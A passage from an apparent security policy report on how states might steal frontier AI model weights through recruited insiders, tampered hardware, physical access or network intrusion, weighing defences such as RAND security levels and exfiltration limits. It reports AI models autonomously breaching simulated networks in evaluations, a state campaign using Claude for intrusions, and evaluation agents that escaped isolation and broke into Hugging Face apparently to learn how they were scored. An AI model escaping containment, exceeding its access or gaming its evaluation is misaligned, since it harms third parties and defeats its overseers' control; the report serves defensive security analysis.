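In this report's terms, Ding was an insider, but no court has found that he was recruited. His case resembles those of other engineers who took files to advance their careers. Peter Kim, a former Broadcom engineer, consulted stolen files while working for a Chinese start-up and was sentenced to eight months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Anthony Levandowski stole Google's plans for self-driving cars, according to the department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. None of the three thefts required a foreign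 intelligence service.

The prison sentences bear on the sceptic's third premise, that a state will use human routes despite the risk of exposure. Each espionage count against Ding carried up to 15 years, but prosecutors couldn't prove the link to the Chinese government even with an 11-day trial and his own applications and pitches as evidence. A careful intelligence service would leave less evidence. A potential recruit who knows this might expect a year in prison at worst, which makes the offer easier to accept. But stealing weights that a government considered vital to national security might bring heavier charges, so the comparison with past cases is uncertain.

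### Two models that leaked

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, then one of the most capable models of its kind, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files online for anyone to download. Journalists at the time treated it as a leak by someone who had received the files legitimately, though nobody has publicly identified the person.

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, said that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. If that is right, checks on Mistral's own staff would not have caught the leaker.

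Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in, which fits the sceptic's view that access matters more than hacking. But the premise concerns well-defended weights, and these were barely defended, because both developers had chosen to give complete files to outsiders, and Meta had given them to many. The leaked models were also smaller than today's frontier models. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

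| Case | Who took or leaked the material | Foreign state's role | What they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2014–15 | One employee convicted, another charged | Proven for the convicted employee | Users' private data |
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee | Not proven | Documents on AI infrastructure |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Reportedly someone with approved access | None known | Weights |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee, according to Mistral | None known | Weights of an older model |

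It is easy to imagine the first row combined with the last two, since an intelligence service that could recruit at Twitter could presumably recruit at an AI company. These cases make it hard to believe that *h* is close to zero. They can't show that it is 0.9 rather than 0.3 at a developer that guards its weights well, and the previous section's model produced very different results for those two values.

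### What case counts can show

Counting cases is one possible way to compare human and remote routes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has listed 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Of these, 46% involved cyber espionage, and about 10% involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

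Besides recruited insiders, the other cases include private citizens who bought restricted technology for illegal export and people like Ding who took secrets to start a business. One entry for a hacking campaign may also cover thefts from many companies, while an entry for a spy usually covers one. So the list doesn't support the idea that China relies on people and neglects hacking, but we can't infer from it which route would work against a particular AI company.

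Such a list can include only cases that somebody discovered and made public. If a hacking operation is half as likely as a human one to become public, the true share of cyber operations would be 63%, not 46%. If it is twice as likely, the true share would be 30%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer. Security companies search for intrusions and publish what they find, which would make hacking over-represented, but many of RAND's national security experts say that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret.

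A 2008 study by Katherine Herbig for PERSEREC, a US defence department centre for personnel security research, covers American spies since 1947. It found that, of those since 1990, two-thirds volunteered and 80% received no payment. If this pattern held for AI companies, a foreign intelligence service might do better to wait for an unhappy employee to volunteer than to search for one, and a company's treatment of its staff would affect its security as much as any defence against foreign recruiters.

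The figure for volunteers is probably also biased. Volunteers have to contact a foreign government, and some have offered their secrets to an undercover FBI agent instead. Recruits whom a professional intelligence service has chosen and trained are less likely to make that mistake, so the spies who escaped notice may include a larger share of recruits than those who were caught. PERSEREC's subjects were also mostly government and military personnel with access to classified information, whose circumstances differ from those of software engineers.

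According to Ding's 2024 indictment, Google discovered his year of uploads after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. An employee working quietly for an intelligence service would have no reason to make such a public appearance. The thefts that reach the courts are likely to be the careless ones, so public cases understate what good recruits can do, which supports the sceptic's case.

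### Making one insider insufficient

The main reply to the insider argument is that a developer can arrange its systems so that no single employee is able to take the weights. RAND's SL3 combines restricted access with shared approval, and the two measures strengthen each other, as an extension of Sella Nevo's example shows. If each employee has a 2% chance of being willing to steal the weights, as in his example, but a theft needs two willing people out of *n*, its chance is:

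P = 1 − 0.98^n − n × 0.02 × 0.98^(n−1)

The second term is the chance that nobody is willing, and the third is the chance that exactly one person is.

| People with access | One willing person is enough | Two willing people are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |

Reducing the group from 50 people to ten and requiring a second approval cuts the chance from 64% to about 2%. The 2% is only illustrative, and it assumes that employees act independently. That assumption fails if a foreign service targets the whole group, because it can recruit two people and coordinate them. By contrast, two dishonest colleagues who didn't know about each other would have trouble cooperating.

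The calculation also assumes that honest employees always refuse. But a busy colleague may approve a request that looks routine, or an attacker might take over the colleague's account and approve the request themselves. Taking over an account requires hacking, so better AI hacking could weaken a control meant to stop insiders.

RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to read its full weights. Researchers can run, test and adjust the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. The interface should be simple and use as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature gives an attacker something to exploit. An employee who wants the weights then has to defeat the interface or find one of the few people who maintain it.

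If Mistral's early customers had used its model only through such an interface, the employee would have had no file to leak. The same is true of LLaMA, although Meta wanted researchers to study the weights directly. A developer that supplies complete models for customers to run on their own machines depends on those customers' staff to keep the weights secret, however good its own security is.

SL3 also includes exercises in which outside specialists test whether an insider could succeed, and a programme through which staff can report security risks. Reporting is especially important for people under threat, but an employee whose relatives have received a visit from the security services is unlikely to report it if doing so would probably lead to dismissal. Controls should cover executives too, because if a chief executive can order an exception to the approval rules, anyone with influence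 over the chief executive may be able to get one. Jensen Huang testified that he had not volunteered his affairs to Nvidia's board, and an official said the FBI had given the company's leadership at least two briefings on Chinese espionage tactics.

These measures work much better for weights than for research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated human-intelligence threats to know-how as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs upwards. Staff may reveal valuable ideas in casual conversation or at a conference, without anyone recruiting them. The researchers' main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people know a whole method. They accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its know-how only at level two.

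### What developers promise

Developers' published commitments are weaker against state-backed insiders than against ordinary ones. A promise to stop "insiders" may cover only disgruntled employees acting alone, not those helped by an intelligence service.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter security standard called ASL-3. The company said it was meant to protect against criminal groups and most employees, but not against states that specifically target the company or what it called sophisticated insiders. The standard's measures still included two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. These controls also hinder a state's recruit, though Anthropic doesn't claim they would stop one.

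A developer that promises to stop only ordinary insiders has in effect conceded part of the sceptic's case. But the concession covers only one company's defences at one time, and the same standard also excluded targeted state hacking, so it gives no reason to think that recruiting or coercing staff was easier than hacking.

### Vetting and its limits

Vetting is meant to reduce the 2% in Nevo's example. An employer can check a candidate's identity, work history, finances and outside interests before granting access, and repeat the checks later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards in their top two levels for protecting know-how, along with restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They think companies may need government help with the vetting, since a private employer can't search intelligence records.

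Even government vetting sometimes fails. Montes and Bishop both held security clearances, and Smith's job was to catch spies. Vetting is better at finding past problems than at predicting a grievance or love affair that begins years after hiring. It reduces the number of risky employees, but a developer would still need controls that work even if one gets through.

Some people propose going further and excluding staff by nationality, which American law restricts. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars most employers from discriminating by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship. Exceptions apply, for instance, where a government contract or regulation requires citizenship or a job needs a security clearance. A private AI company with no such requirement has much less freedom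 than a defence contractor to choose staff by nationality.

A ban would also deprive American companies of much of their talent, and some of the people turned away might go to Chinese competitors. A study by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, found that among top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States.

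The policy could also be unfair. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022, after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. The head of the department's national security division found no evidence of bias in the department's decisions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception that it used a lower standard for investigating and prosecuting people with ties to China. Such suspicion may also make employees less willing to tell a security team about threats against their families, which is what the team most needs to hear from them.

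Nationality is a poor guide to individual risk. A nationality rule would have missed Montes, Howard and Smith, who were all Americans. It would have flagged Ding, a Chinese national and permanent US resident, but also a great many innocent colleagues. Ding's conduct was more informative. Prosecutors said he concealed his roles at two other companies from Google and had an intern use his badge so that he seemed to be at the office while he was in China. An employer can check staff of every nationality for undisclosed jobs and false attendance records.

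## Physical access and tampering with hardware in the supply chain

An intelligence service that fails to recruit anyone with access to the weights may still reach the machines that hold them, by sending people to the building or altering the equipment before it arrives. States have done both, though no public case involves model weights. These operations depend on travel, premises and shipping, so the sceptic's second premise, that AI barely changes the human and physical routes, should be easier to defend here.

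### What an intruder gains at the machine

According to RAND, someone with physical access to a system can usually get the sensitive information on it. An intruder might remove a drive, capture the key that unlocks encrypted files, or attach a device that records passwords or gives somebody remote control. Encryption alone doesn't protect the weights, because a planted device can stay in place until an authorised user unlocks them. The tools can be cheap; RAND found a USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip on sale for $180.

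Intruders can gain physical access by deception or by force. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, thieves posing as overnight cleaners attached keystroke recorders to computers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. At a Chicago data centre, robbers incapacitated the guard and took servers in the site's fourth break-in within two years. The equipment was worth only thousands of dollars, so the robbery is better evidence of poor guarding than of skill at extracting data.

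Close access has drawbacks that remote hacking doesn't. A team can visit only one site at a time, and police can arrest its members. In 2018, the Dutch caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in The Hague. RAND notes that a service can lower its risk by anonymously hiring local criminals, but this works best against places that are easy to enter, such as an employee's home. A break-in at a well-guarded site takes trained people, whom investigators can more easily trace to a state.

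### Altered equipment in the public record

The best-documented example of interdiction comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal newsletter from 2010 in which an NSA manager explained the method. Staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to a customer, took them to a secret location, added implants and repackaged them for delivery. One implant took several months to contact the agency, which then used it to explore the customer's network. Cisco, whose boxes appeared in a published photograph, complained to President Obama and later began sending some customers' equipment to decoy addresses.

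The NSA's programme shows that a state can alter data-centre equipment without the manufacturer's help. But American companies made and shipped much of that equipment, so the NSA had an easier job than China would have with servers bound for Texas. In the chain model from earlier, the implants supplied only the foothold, and hackers still had to reach the data and get it out over the network.

A state can also control the supplier. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold weakened machines to more than a hundred governments. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018, and the full story became public only in 2020. Customers can therefore fail to notice a compromised supplier for decades, although the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines.

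The intelligence agencies that owned Crypto AG could already intercept their targets' encrypted messages, which were sent by radio and cable, so the weakened machines only had to make those messages readable. An AI developer doesn't broadcast its weights, so a flaw in its encryption would help only a thief who could also get hold of the encrypted files.

In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded across Lebanon and Syria, followed a day later by walkie-talkies. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Israel had sold the devices through front companies, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged approving the pager operation. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. A buyer's inspection may therefore fail if the supplier designed the product to pass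 it.

However, Hezbollah's pagers only had to receive a signal and explode. An implant in a server would have to find the weights, get around their encryption and move terabytes of data while the operator monitored its network. Hezbollah was also buying through intermediaries it knew little about, whereas a large AI company can deal directly with manufacturers and visit their factories.

The allegation closest to the AI case remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Investigators hired by Supermicro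 found no malicious chips, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

RAND includes Chinese tampering with server hardware among its examples, but only as an allegation. If the reports of tampering were true, China could already tamper with servers at the factory on a large scale, but so far the reports only show how hard such a claim is to settle.

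### Who builds and services AI servers

Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the servers at plants in several countries. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the American standards institute NIST, describes this supply chain as concentrated and "poorly secured". Guo and Tomlinson blame the intense demand for AI hardware, which has shortened product cycles.

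The risk extends to equipment that does no computing. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and says Chinese-made components are especially risky. These may be hard to avoid because, according to Carnegie Mellon University, China has a considerable lead in the electrical technologies that data centres share with power grids. US agencies have started banning some foreign-made data-centre equipment, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* by the law firm Wiley.

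Tampered cooling or power equipment is a more obvious threat to a data centre's operation than to its secrets. A saboteur could use a power transformer to shut the site down, but not to copy a model. The equipment helps a thief only if it connects to a network that leads to the weights. RAND says hackers got into the retailer Target this way, through its heating and cooling system, and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers. Once the equipment was in place, the intrusion was remote, so better AI hacking would help with an attack like it.

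Maintenance gives people a reason to be on site. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* describes a contractor that serves 80% of the world's data centre operators and offers security staff and technology from construction onwards. A foreign intelligence service that placed an agent with such a company might reach several developers' machines without any developer having hired that person. Some operators are reducing their dependence on outsiders by building their own electrical substations.

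A service that alters servers before delivery also needs at least one of them to end up running the right model. One may be enough, since a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory and can hold a complete two-terabyte model. Altering more servers makes success more likely, but it also makes discovery more likely. Suppose one server in ten at a site runs the model the service wants. If the service alters 20 servers at random, the chance that at least one of them runs it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. But if the operator has a 5% chance of noticing each alteration, the chance that it notices at least one is 64%, and it would then probably search for the others.

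### Data centres abroad

IAPS expects that energy shortages and slow permitting will push many AI data centres outside the West, where it considers them "especially vulnerable". In May 2025, for example, OpenAI announced plans for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. To serve its best model from such a site, a developer has to keep a copy of the weights there.

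A host state that wants to steal the weights avoids most of the difficulty and risk of close access. Its customs officers can hold a shipment, its immigration office decides which foreign engineers may enter, and its police won't arrest an intruder the government sent. It can also give orders to the local companies that supply power, guards and maintenance.

A host could also take the machines openly. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. But an open seizure would warn the developer, which might have time to delete its keys. The host would also probably lose future chips and investment. There's no public evidence that the UAE intends to take anyone's weights, and a country that wants to become a centre for AI has good reason not to. The greater danger may be a third country that bribes or infiltrates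 the host's security services.

Developers hope to use confidential computing to protect weights on other people's premises. It also lets a chip prove to a distant owner that it is running approved software. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. The keys also let them fake proof that Nvidia's chips were running in protected mode. RAND had warned in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. So the technology may stop a remote hacker or a curious administrator but fail against a host state that can work on the machine undisturbed.

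The sceptic is largely right about weights held in an untrustworthy country, because the host may have a high chance of stealing them no matter how good AI becomes at hacking. But the developer chooses where to put its weights, so it can keep its most valuable models at home and run weaker ones abroad.

### Carrying the weights out

Limiting a connection to one megabit a second, as in the earlier example, makes a two-terabyte transfer take months. It doesn't stop someone on site with a portable drive, who could copy the same data in about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second and carry it out.

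RAND's stricter levels limit the total data that can leave. The table shows how long each limit would delay a thief who used the whole allowance for weights. The last column assumes the thief first compresses each weight to four bits, because RAND notes that models still perform decently at that size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Two terabytes | 500 gigabytes (four bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
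| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, isolated network) | 40 months | 10 months |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month (one researcher's quota, an SL3 option) | 167 years | 42 years |

At this model size, SL5's limit is looser than SL4's. But SL5 also requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, so a thief couldn't simply use up the allowance. RAND warns that part of a model might be dangerous on its own, and recommends setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. SL4's allowance for a two-terabyte model would then fall from 100 gigabytes a year to 10, and even the compressed copy would take 50 years to transfer out.

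Limits like these make physical removal more attractive. If a limit cuts a thief's chance of getting the weights out over the network from 50% to 5%, a 20% chance of carrying them out becomes the better option. The limits also restrict what AI can contribute, because hacking skill can't make a slow cable faster. This holds only if the limit is in the hardware, as SL4 requires, since a hacker might be able to switch off a limit set in software.

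The limits also restrict how many users a developer can serve, though. SL4's limit of 100 gigabytes a year is about three kilobytes a second, or roughly 800 tokens a second, which is enough for a few dozen people reading answers at the same time. A company with millions of users would have to split its service among a huge number of separately protected systems or accept a looser limit. As long as developers choose looser limits, attackers can still steal weights over the network, and AI hacking can help them do it.

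Stealing an encryption key requires moving far less data than stealing the weights. A typical key has 256 bits, so an implant that leaked one bit a second through a faint radio signal would need about four minutes to send it. At the same speed, two terabytes of weights would take around 500,000 years. RAND reports that many people consider leaking full weights through such signals infeasible, but keys are a realistic target. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, which might come from a hacked backup, a removed drive or a recruited employee.

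### Which steps AI could speed up

Altering a server involves technical work as well as logistics, and AI affects the two very differently.

| Step | What it mainly depends on | Could AI speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning where equipment is going | Suppliers' and shippers' records | Yes, through hacking and analysis |
| Finding a flaw in firmware | Skilled researchers | Yes |
| Designing an implant | Engineers, sample hardware, testing | Partly |
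| Making it | Parts and workshops | Very little |
| Reaching the shipment or machine | People, cover stories, local help | Very little |
| Getting the weights out | Network limits, or a courier | Over a network, partly |

AI can do some of the preparation for an attack that requires physical access, even if a person still has to reach the device. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that its researchers had used an AI tool to help find 20 previously unknown flaws in three open-source programs that start up computers and other devices. The company estimated that the AI had saved about a week of work. It also thought that attackers would probably need physical access to exploit the flaws in two of the programs. Models have improved since then, so they could probably save more time today.

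Faster preparation helps a thief most when preparation is the main obstacle. Suppose an intelligence service has a 30% chance of building a working implant and a 40% chance of getting it into the right server, for an overall chance of 12%. If AI raises the first figure to 60%, the overall chance doubles to 24%. But if the service could already build the implant 90% of the time, raising that to 100% would only increase the overall chance from 36% to 40%. The NSA had a catalogue of ready-made implants by 2008, which suggests that the top services are closer to the second case. AI probably helps less experienced services more, but the sceptical argument isn't about those services.

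However, new AI chips and servers arrive almost every year, and an implant for one generation may not work on the next. Even a top intelligence service has to keep finding new flaws, and it may have only a few months between the first samples and the shipments it wants to alter. Faster research could determine whether an implant is ready in time.

Better hacking can also remove the need to touch the hardware. The NSA could install one implant, which hid in the start-up firmware of Dell servers, either by intercepting a server during shipping or over a network. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can install this kind of malware in AI data centres if they rent a whole server or take over its baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. Such malware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

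In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used software for baseboard management controllers, the chips that let operators manage servers remotely. The flaw let a remote attacker bypass the login, and in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* identifies the controllers as a gap in existing standards and warns that one compromise can spread across a cluster. Operators usually keep the controllers on a separate network, which an attacker has to reach first. A remote attacker who succeeds gains much of the access that intercepting hardware in transit would provide, and can do this on many machines without sending anyone.

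The second premise is therefore right about moving people and equipment, but wrong about much of the accompanying technical work. The sceptic's argument is strongest for isolated sites, but even their isolation is rarely perfect. One of RAND's experts said that tests of classified networks with no intended outside connection found about 300 unintended communications a year. Capable software inside such a network could look for more of them.

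### RAND's physical defences

RAND's top two security levels try to make it hard to reach the machines, and hard to take anything useful from them.

| Threat | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reaches the machine | Guards and electronic systems stop any one or two people entering without further approval | Several armed guards, and nobody works alone |
| Someone attaches a device | No phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby; staff remove or seal USB ports | Frequent inspections for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables |
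| Someone captures a key or reads the memory | Confidential computing that also resists physical attack | Weights stay in an isolated network or in tamper-proof modules that can't output them |
| Someone alters hardware before delivery | Audits of the code in all hardware | In-house hardware, or suppliers that highly reliable sources such as national security agencies recommend |

A developer could hire guards and ban phones within months, but securing the hardware takes much longer. In 2024 RAND knew of no existing module that could run a large model while physically preventing anyone from extracting its weights. Engineers would have to work out how to run a model efficiently across thousands of such modules. RAND also wants them to verify the most important components mathematically, and it singled out network cards and AI chips as especially large gaps in hardware auditing. An AI company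 can't audit a chip whose maker keeps the design secret, so it needs the cooperation of suppliers such as Nvidia.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes a national effort lasting two to three years, starting with small pilot sites that only run finished models. The government would also map shipping routes to find where someone could tamper with equipment, and might stockpile critical components so that developers could expand quickly without buying from riskier suppliers.

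Work on standards has begun. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said her SL5 Task Force wanted to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group is working with more than 50 participants, including chip providers and data centre operators, to draft a standard that covers physical and supply-chain security. NIST (2026) put a talk on its SL5 proposals on the agenda of a July workshop. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, however, covers only the computing environment. It discusses tampered hardware as a threat but leaves the site perimeter, the building, power, cooling, and the wider supply chain and personnel to a separate project.

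Operators are building AI data centres without waiting for the standards. IAPS points out that the pace of construction is unprecedented, and that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later.

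## Remote intrusion and what AI has added to it

A foreign service that can take the weights over a network does not need a recruit or an altered server. States were breaking into well-defended technology companies over networks long before AI could do much of the work. Those cases test the sceptic's first premise, that a state depends on insiders, physical access or altered hardware to steal well-defended weights. They also show what top services could already do without AI.

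### State break-ins with no known insider

In January 2010 Google announced that intruders operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. The campaign, later called Operation Aurora, also targeted at least 20 other large companies. The New York Times reported that the intruders had taken code for the system that handled log-ins across Google's services. Google reportedly investigated whether any of its staff in China had helped, but nobody has publicly shown that any did.

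The SolarWinds breach, one of RAND's supply-chain examples, reached far more organisations. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. About 18,000 customers received the altered software, and the White House said in 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, a leading security company, lost some of its own attack-testing tools and then uncovered the campaign, about nine months after the altered software began circulating. Microsoft found that the intruders had downloaded some of its source code.

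In 2023 a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let it pass as a legitimate user. A US government review board called the intrusion preventable and found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group got the key. Microsoft's leading theory involved an engineer's hijacked account, which would make the theft remote, but an insider could still have been involved.

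The SVR broke into Microsoft again in November 2023. For about seven weeks it had access to the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. It was partly looking for what Microsoft knew about the SVR. In March 2024 Microsoft said the intruders had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems.

Microsoft has one of the largest security teams in the world, yet two states stole valuable material from it within a year. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a top intelligence service can't achieve much without an insider. But the intruders mostly took emails and code, and a signing key is tiny compared with a model.

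The closest precedent for a theft as large as a model's weights is one The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009. Citing current and former officials, it said intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter jet. They reportedly couldn't reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection. So by 2009 spies could apparently steal a model's worth of data over a network, but keeping computers offline could apparently stop them.

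A long stay also makes a large transfer less conspicuous. A thief with seven weeks could move two terabytes at an average of about four megabits a second, roughly what streaming a high-definition film uses. With nine months, the thief would need only 0.7 megabits a second. A limit on speed alone therefore does little to stop a patient intruder. RAND's limits on total outgoing data would delay the same transfer for much longer.

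### How far AI hacking has come

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and measures how far models get in attacking them. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

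In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. Luck could explain much of that rise, since each version had only ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower.

The trend across many models is better evidence. AISI estimates the longest cyber task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI could no longer measure their limits well, because they reliably solved its longest tasks and only six of its tasks would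 take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

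On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they finished.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
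| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports the Zero Energy counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Luck is a poor explanation for them, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all twelve runs only about one time in 20.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI said both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

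In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. Its framework reserves the level for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, but Zero Energy offers some outside support for it. OpenAI limits access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. A thief with the weights would escape those restrictions and gain a very capable hacking tool.

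### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the models can break in from outside. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of Windows' security features.

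The models' goal was administrative control of the research network. They didn't have to find a two-terabyte file, defeat its encryption or move it past a limit on outgoing data. Zero Energy mainly measured the middle step of the chain described earlier, getting from a foothold to the protected systems.

It is unclear whether a frontier developer would be an easier or harder target than Zero Energy. Zero Energy is small and keeps everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations depend on cloud services. It also has no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a working company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results don't prove that AI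 can reliably breach any hardened organisation and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview had no security team and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so it could score high even if its attack set off many of them. This is a bigger problem for judging state theft than for judging crime, because an intelligence service often wants to stay hidden for months, while a criminal may not mind if the victim notices an hour later.

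Other omissions lead the results to understate what the models can do. AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model would improve performance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A state service would have skilled people guiding the model, and AISI hasn't measured how much they could achieve together.

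None of these ranges tested whether a model could get data out of a network with no outside connection. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start some runs outside the network and others inside. The sceptic's argument is strongest for weights held on an isolated site, and that case will remain largely untested until AISI makes these changes.

### AI in real attacks

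In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude also hindered them by reporting credentials that didn't work.

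China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its claims. If Anthropic is right, a state was already using AI to automate intrusions more than a year ago, with a much weaker model than today's. Bengio and colleagues also note that several AI companies have reported state-associated groups using their tools in cyber operations.

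In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any state's involvement. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents in a supposedly isolated environment. Some escaped, broke into Hugging Face and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had taken part and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

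Hugging Face mostly hosts models that anyone can download, so the attack is weak evidence about how well frontier developers guard their weights. The failure of isolation is more worrying. A developer might cut its weights off from the internet but still run capable agents on the same network. Those agents would already be inside the outer defences, without anyone recruiting an employee or hacking in from outside. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' exercise ranked studying this threat fifth among the most cost-effective priorities for AI security.

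### Break-ins at AI companies

Frontier developers have also been targets. In 2024 OpenAI said its security controls had blocked malicious emails that a suspected China-based group sent to its employees. Other intruders have got further, though none is publicly known to have taken a frontier model.

| Target and date | Intruder | What they reached | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | An unidentified outsider | Internal messages, including details about GPT-4 | No sign of access |
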